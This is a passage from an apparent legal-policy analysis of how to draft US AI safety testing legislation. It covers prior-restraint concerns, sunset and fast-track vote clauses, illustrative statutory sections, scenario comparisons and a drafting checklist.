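Developers may also invoke the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of *prior restraints*, which are orders that block speech before it is published. If models count as speech, a regulator's power to approve them before release is a prior restraint.

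Supporters of this argument can cite a 2000 appeals court ruling on encryption software, which held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers study and share model weights in a similar way, and developers make many choices about how a model should answer. But hardly anyone can read weights as a message, and the government is concerned with what the model can do. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted the program's function. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that early stage of the case.

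The Supreme Court has not settled the question for AI models. The claim seems strongest for a researcher who publishes weights with a paper and weakest for a company selling access to a model on its own servers. This is awkward for safety because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

To prepare for an unfavourable ruling, a drafter should make the trigger depend on dangerous abilities and never on the opinions a model expresses. The procedure could follow *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. A short hold followed by fast court review would come close to meeting those requirements. A rule that made the developer prove its model safe when test scores were borderline would be much harder to defend.

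### What a later Congress can undo

A provision barring Congress from repealing or postponing the escalation clause before 2033 would have no legal force. Each Congress has the same power to legislate as the one before it, so an ordinary statute can repeal an earlier one even if the earlier one requires a two-thirds vote. That is why Congress could keep moving the spaceflight date.

Congress can also leave a power in the statute but refuse to fund it. From 1992, it barred the federal firearms agency from spending money on applications to restore gun rights, although the law still allowed people to apply. An annual spending law could disable an AI approval power in the same way.

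Fast-track procedures are even weaker, because the Constitution lets each house set its own rules. One house can therefore suspend a promised vote without the agreement of the other house or the President, as the House did with the Medicare procedure. A drafter can only make a provision harder to undo.

### Delegation in the EU and Britain

The EU allows the kind of legislative veto that *Chadha* forbids in the United States. Either the European Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act, such as a new compute threshold, without the other's agreement, and either can revoke the Commission's authority to adopt such acts. The EU treaties also limit delegated acts to "non-essential" parts of a law, so the Commission can adjust which models the AI Act covers but would need new legislation to introduce a licence for releasing them.

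Britain has fewer limits. Parliament can let ministers write almost any rule by *statutory instrument*, a form of secondary legislation, and courts check only that the minister stays within the Act and acts lawfully. Some instruments need a vote of approval, while others stand unless either house objects, usually within 40 days, and objections are rare. A British testing law could therefore include an approval power that a minister activates with the consent of both houses, without a new Act.

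British Acts also often let ministers decide when particular sections come into force, which creates a dormant power whose only trigger is the minister's choice. In 1928 Parliament passed an Act to fix the date of Easter, and no government has ever brought it into force. In 1995 Britain's highest court ruled that a minister who had not yet started a statutory compensation scheme for crime victims could not simply abandon it for a cheaper one. The minister had to keep considering whether to start the scheme, but the court did not order a start date.

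## Drafting and testing a complete set of clauses

A drafter who has settled these questions separately still has to combine the answers in a single law, where a date in one clause can stop another from working. S. 2938 is a convenient starting point because it already has a timetable. If Congress enacted it on 1 July 2027, the Secretary of Energy would have to set up the testing programme by 29 September 2027 (day 90) and send Congress the first plan by 25 June 2028 (day 360). Updates would follow every year, and the programme would end on 1 July 2034.

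Some published proposals have useful parts. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would end the whole law after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The Center for AI Policy's model law (2025) includes deployment permits and emergency powers. Both proposals would give the government some power over releases from the start, so neither needs a clause to activate that power later.

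The clauses below are illustrations, not finished legislative text. They use "shall" for a duty and "may not" for a prohibition, as the House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026) recommends, because "shall not" can be read in some odd ways. They build on sections 3 to 5 of S. 2938 and, like that bill, put the Secretary of Energy in charge.

### Repairs that any version needs

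> *Illustration: additions to sections 3 and 4*
>
> "Dangerous capability" means the ability to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The Secretary may raise or lower the computing threshold by rule. The Secretary may also order a developer to submit a system below the threshold if there is reason to believe it has a dangerous capability. A developer shall submit a covered system for testing before deploying it, and may not deploy it until the programme reports the result or 30 days pass, whichever comes first. Before deploying a system that the programme reports to have a dangerous capability, the developer shall publish a summary of the result and its response.

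A real bill would list several capabilities. Legislative Counsel's guide explains that a definition with "means" covers only what it lists, while one with "includes" leaves room for more. "Includes" would let the Secretary act on a danger Congress hadn't thought of, but a developer's lawyers could argue that the power has no clear limit.

The 30-day limit settles when a developer has done enough to "participate", which S. 2938 leaves open. The power to order a test of a single system avoids the delay of making a new rule. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) warns that ordinary rulemaking is too slow to keep up with improvements in algorithmic efficiency.

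S. 2938 does not mention money, but Congress could fund the duties it creates anyway. According to the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, a duty to act implicitly authorises Congress to provide any amount for it, and stating a figure would only set a limit. Congress would still have to provide the money.

### A version that can escalate

This version is for a drafter who wants approval power to be available once testers find a dangerous system.

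> *Illustration: section 6, trigger*
>
> If the programme reports that a system has a dangerous capability, the Secretary shall confirm or reject the result within 45 days. The developer may not deploy the system before the Secretary decides. If the Secretary misses the deadline, the developer may deploy the system only with the safeguards that the programme recommended.

> *Illustration: section 7, dormant power*
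>
> On confirming the result, the Secretary shall forbid deployment of the system, set conditions on deployment, or publish the reasons for allowing it. An order may apply to a system that the developer has already deployed. An order also covers any system that a developer makes by modifying the named system or by training mainly on its outputs.

The second paragraph of section 7 adapts a provision in the July FRONTIER Act. Without that paragraph, a developer could fine-tune a forbidden model slightly and release the result under another name. Section 7 also doesn't depend on any regulation, so slow rulemaking can't delay the power once the trigger is met. The drafter would have to extend the fines in section 4 to breaches of these two sections.

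> *Illustration: section 8, ending an order*
>
> An order shall state the conditions for ending it. After changing the system or its safeguards, the developer may request a new test on fresh tasks. Within 30 days of the request, the Secretary shall end the order if the system, with its safeguards switched on, scores no more than four-fifths of the score that counts as a dangerous capability on that test.

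If the trigger is 50 tasks out of 100, the system has to score 40 or less for the escalation to end, so that useless safeguards rarely pass by luck. The FRONTIER Act likewise requires the Secretary to state the criteria for lifting an order, and to lift it once the developer meets them. It allows only 14 days to answer a request, which is probably too short if testers have to run the system again.

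> *Illustration: section 9, end date (replacing section 5(d))*
>
> The duty to submit every covered system ends on 30 June 2033.
>
> Until 30 June 2035, the Secretary may still require a test of a particular system if an incident or a voluntary test gives reason to believe that the system has a dangerous capability. Sections 6 to 8 apply to that system.
>
> Existing orders continue until they end under section 8. Duties of secrecy have no end date.

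The programme itself no longer has an end date, so voluntary testing can continue. A drafter who needs votes from people who want a temporary law could give up the extra two years.

> *Illustration: section 10, review and vote*
>
> By 30 June 2031, the Comptroller General shall publish an evaluation of this Act. If the evaluation is unfinished, the Comptroller General shall publish the draft and the evidence on that date. The Comptroller General shall update the figures by 15 January 2033.
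>
> By 1 February 2033, the majority leader of each House shall introduce this joint resolution: "That the duty to submit systems under section 4 of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act continues until June 30, 2039."
>
> If a committee has not reported the resolution by 15 March, any member may call it up. Each House shall vote by 30 April, after no more than 10 hours of debate and without amendment. A House that receives the resolution from the other shall vote on the text it receives.

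The Congressional Research Service's *"Fast-Track" or Expedited Procedures* explains what such a clause has to do: set a deadline for the committee, get the measure out of a committee that doesn't act, give it priority on the floor, limit debate and amendments, and deal with a matching measure from the other house. Leaving out any one of these can let opponents stall the measure.

The Congressional Research Service's *Expedited Procedures in the House* (2015) examined 54 sets of fast-track procedures and found that more than a quarter let a committee kill a measure by doing nothing. The nuclear waste law of 1982 automatically removes a resolution from a slow committee, but the Speaker then decides whether the House will consider it. About half of the 54 sets give the exact wording of the measure, which avoids arguments over which measures qualify.

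The Senate part of section 10 resembles the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which Congress can use to overturn agency rules. Under that Act, 30 senators can take a resolution out of committee after 20 days, and the Senate can then pass it by a simple majority after at most 10 hours of debate. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026) counts 43 rules that Congress had overturned under the Act by October 2026, 23 of them in the current Congress. The Act has no fast track for initial consideration in the House, so section 10 has to provide one.

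Section 10 uses calendar dates because the House has blocked votes on tariff emergencies by declaring that days don't count. The Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of Senate Amendment to H. Con. Res. 14* (2025) contains one such resolution, and House leaders kept votes blocked for nearly a year. In February 2026, three Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat another such resolution 217 to 214, according to Roll Call's *House rejects rule that would block floor votes to end tariffs* (2026). A house can still waive section 10 altogether, but it can't get around the dates by declaring that days don't count.

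Because amendments are banned, members can use this resolution only to keep the testing duty as it is. The drafter could instead fast-track whatever renewal bill the Secretary proposes, as Congress has done for trade agreements. But the Secretary would then choose the only proposal on offer, like the official in Romer and Rosenthal's model. It is safer to fast-track a plain renewal and leave new powers to an ordinary bill.

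### A version that expires unless testing proves its worth

This version includes the repairs but leaves out sections 6 to 8, so it does not give the Secretary approval power. It expires two years earlier, and supporters must show results before using the fast track.

> *Illustration.* The duty to submit a covered system ends on 30 June 2031. By 31 December 2030, the Comptroller General shall report whether testing found a dangerous capability that the developer had not reported, or led a developer to add a safeguard that worked. If the evaluation is unfinished, the Comptroller General shall publish the draft and the evidence on that date. A member may call up a resolution to renew the duty for four years, under the procedure in section 10, only if the Comptroller General reports that testing did either of these things. Each House shall vote on that resolution by 30 April 2031.

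Sunset periods in American states typically run from four to twelve years, according to Baugus and Bose, so four years is at the short end.

The Comptroller General can't extend or end the law, so the clause avoids the problem in *Bowsher v. Synar*. A favourable report only allows a renewal bill to use the fast track, where supporters need a simple majority in the Senate. Without one, Congress could still renew the law through an ordinary bill, but supporters would usually need 60 senators to end debate.

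The weakness is that testing may work by deterrence. If developers fix their systems before submitting them because they know a test is coming, the programme will find nothing and appear useless. The evaluator should therefore also look at what developers changed in the weeks before submission. Those running the programme will be tempted to exaggerate a finding in 2030, so outsiders should repeat any test that the case for renewal depends on.

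### A version that stays access-only

This version also contains the repairs and leaves out sections 6 to 8. It has no end date and rules out approval power explicitly.

> *Illustration.* The Secretary may not use a test result to forbid, delay or set conditions on the deployment of a system. By 30 June 2031, and every four years after that, the Comptroller General shall publish an evaluation of how accurate the tests are and how long they take. If an evaluation is unfinished, the Comptroller General shall publish the draft and the evidence on the due date. The Secretary shall answer each recommendation within 90 days.

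The first sentence has a precedent. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which lists the powers to halt AI systems in many legal texts, includes an American text (evidently the June 2026 executive order) that expressly disclaims any licensing or preclearance requirement.

The sentence restricts only the Secretary of Energy, so another official could still act on the test results under another law. ARI wrote in August 2026 that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, a drafter who wants access-only testing should extend the prohibition to every federal official. The government would then be unable to act on the results even if testers found a grave danger, which is the strongest reason not to choose this version.

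### Five events

The table assumes that Congress enacted each text on 1 July 2027. In the first two events, the developer submitted the system on 1 August 2028.

| Event | S. 2938 as introduced | Escalation version | Expiry version | Access-only version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Month 14.** On 21 August 2028 the programme reports a dangerous capability | Developer may release that day. Secretary need not tell Congress until the update due on 25 June 2029 | Developer must wait. Secretary must decide by 5 October. If the Secretary doesn't, developer may release from 6 October with the recommended safeguards | Developer may release that day, after publishing the result and its response | Developer may release that day, after publishing the result and its response |
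| **False alarm.** The report of 21 August is wrong, and testers find the error on 11 September | Developer may already have released. Nobody has to correct the report | Secretary may clear the system on 11 September and must decide by 5 October | Developer may already have released, with a rebuttal. Comptroller General may count the error against the programme in December 2030 | Developer may already have released, with a rebuttal. Comptroller General may report the error in June 2031 |
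| **Late review.** The department withholds data or misses its date | No plan arrives on 25 June 2028. Congress may complain, but the law sets no penalty | Comptroller General publishes the draft on 30 June 2031. The 2033 vote goes ahead | Comptroller General publishes the draft on 31 December 2030. If it doesn't show worth, supporters need an ordinary bill by 30 June 2031 | Comptroller General publishes the draft on 30 June 2031. Testing continues |
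| **Deadlock.** Congress has not renewed the law by its end date | Programme ends on 1 July 2034. Read literally, the law lets nobody release a new covered system | From 1 July 2033 developers may release without a test. Secretary may still demand one on evidence of danger until 30 June 2035 | From 1 July 2031 developers may release without a test. Secretary may only ask for volunteers | No end date, so developers must keep submitting systems |
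| **Obsolete threshold.** On 1 February 2029 the Secretary learns of a dangerous system, trained with half the threshold computation, due for release on 1 March | Secretary may propose a new definition. Developer may release on 1 March unless Congress has approved it | Secretary may order a test on 1 February. If the developer submits that day, the programme has until 3 March. A dangerous result starts the 45-day hold | Secretary may order a test on 1 February. Developer may release by 3 March, after publishing any dangerous result | Secretary may order a test on 1 February. Developer may release by 3 March, after publishing any dangerous result |

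In the first event, S. 2938 fails partly because of unlucky timing. The Secretary's first plan would have reached Congress eight weeks before the discovery, and the next wouldn't be due for another ten months.

The escalation version handles that event well only because the developer had not yet released the system. If testers found the same capability in a system already on sale, the public could keep using it for up to 45 days while the Secretary decided. ARI proposes emergency orders that take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them. A drafter could add a power to issue such orders for released systems.

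Under the escalation version, a developer loses between 21 and 45 days to a false alarm, and more if the Secretary wrongly confirms the result. The Center for AI Policy's model law provides compensation for innocent parties after an emergency intervention. Compensation would make false alarms less unfair here too, though it might make a Secretary reluctant to confirm a true result.

The Secretary can use the new power over systems below the threshold only if he or she knows the system exists. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) similarly criticizes the EU AI Act because its triggers in practice rely on officials already knowing a small group of leading models. A little-known developer could release a dangerous system on 1 March under any of the four texts.

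### How the clauses affect each other

#### A review that comes too late

The last yearly update under S. 2938 would be due on 25 June 2034, six days before the programme ended. ARI's blueprint requires the Government Accountability Office to review each function before the law expires, but doesn't specify how long before, so a bill that copied its wording would allow a review in the final week.

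Holding a review earlier leaves less evidence to assess. The escalation version schedules the evaluation two years before the end date, when the programme has run for about three years and nine months, and adds an update just before the vote. The expiry version does not run long enough for this schedule. Its evaluation comes six months before the end, and moving it a year earlier would cut the evidence from about three years to two.

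#### An end date that hides the trigger

After June 2033, the Secretary would have to rely mainly on incidents to detect a dangerous system, because a developer that suspects its system is dangerous is the least likely to volunteer it for testing. S. 2938 defines an "adverse AI incident" but does not require anyone to report one. A duty to report serious incidents should therefore last at least as long as the dormant power.

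#### A power that Congress repeals before anyone uses it

If no system meets the trigger by 2030, opponents can argue that the power is unnecessary and add its repeal to a budget deal, as they did with Medicare's payment board. The drafter can make repeal less attractive by tying the power to a protection that developers want:

> *Illustration*
>
> Until Congress repeals section 7, only that section authorises a federal official to restrict a system because it has a dangerous capability.

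Developers who got section 7 repealed would then also lose their protection from improvised restrictions. That protection would matter a good deal to them if officials are already holding up releases as ARI describes. Congress could repeal section 7 and rewrite the sentence to keep the protection, but opponents would have to ask for that openly.

#### A trigger without a test

Congress can also disable the trigger by overturning the rule that sets the test. The Congressional Review Act covers a rule that adopts a test or changes the threshold, though not an order about one system. After Congress disapproves a rule, the agency may not issue a substantially similar one unless a new law authorizes it. Most courts that have considered the matter refuse to review disputes under the Act.

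A President who supports testing can veto a resolution of disapproval, so the danger is greatest after a change of administration. The Congressional Review Act gives a new Congress another chance to overturn rules from the last months of the previous one. The drafter should let the programme use any sound published test until a rule is in force.

### A checklist for any draft

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares reporting duties by whether each one names an addressee, a trigger, a period and a consequence. The same four elements are worth checking for in every duty in a testing law.

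Drafters also tend to be precise about the wrong things. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's blueprint specified pre-emption of state law in far more detail than its measurement methods or thresholds.

Small drafting errors matter too. The July FRONTIER Act lets an official raise the thresholds in "subsections" (l), (o) and (v) of section 2, but section 2 has only numbered paragraphs. A company facing large fines might challenge the wording in court, though the court would probably work out what Congress meant.

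| Question to ask of the draft | Failure behind it |
|---|---|
| Does each duty say who must do what, by when, and what follows if they don't? | A court would not make the Interior Department finish a review when the text only said "to review" |
| Who gains if a date moves, and can they persuade Congress to move it? | Congress postponed the end of the spaceflight learning period at least seven times |
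| Can an official avoid the consequence by not making the finding? | EPA moved St. Louis to a stricter smog class more than five years late |
| Will the trigger be met early enough to prevent harm? | Bank capital fell too late in 2008 and gave no warning in 2023 |
| Must someone update the threshold, and can they do it without the legislature? | By April 2026 the European Commission had not committed to changing its outdated compute threshold |
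| Does the consequence fall on one company or on the whole industry? | Health providers united against Medicare's payment board, and Congress repealed it unused |
| Does leaving the restricted category take stronger proof than entering it? | One lower projection restarts the two-year count for a Medicare funding warning |
| Does an outsider carry out the review, with a right to the data? | Britain's environment department completed none of its 49 due reviews on time |
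| Can the promised vote reach the floor if leaders ignore it? | Congress let 78 review periods for the Iran emergency pass before it began reviewing emergencies |
| Does the end date avoid other crises in Congress? | The cyber information law expired on the same day as the government's funding |
| Would anyone influential feel a lapse within weeks? | Chemical plant security ended in 2023, and Congress had not restored it two years later |
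| If a court strikes out one clause, does the rest still make sense? | The Supreme Court removed Congress's veto over deportation decisions but left the Attorney General's power in place |
| Are the measurement clauses as detailed as the rest, and do the cross-references work? | OpenAI's blueprint left most of the measuring to others, and the July FRONTIER Act cites subsections that don't exist |
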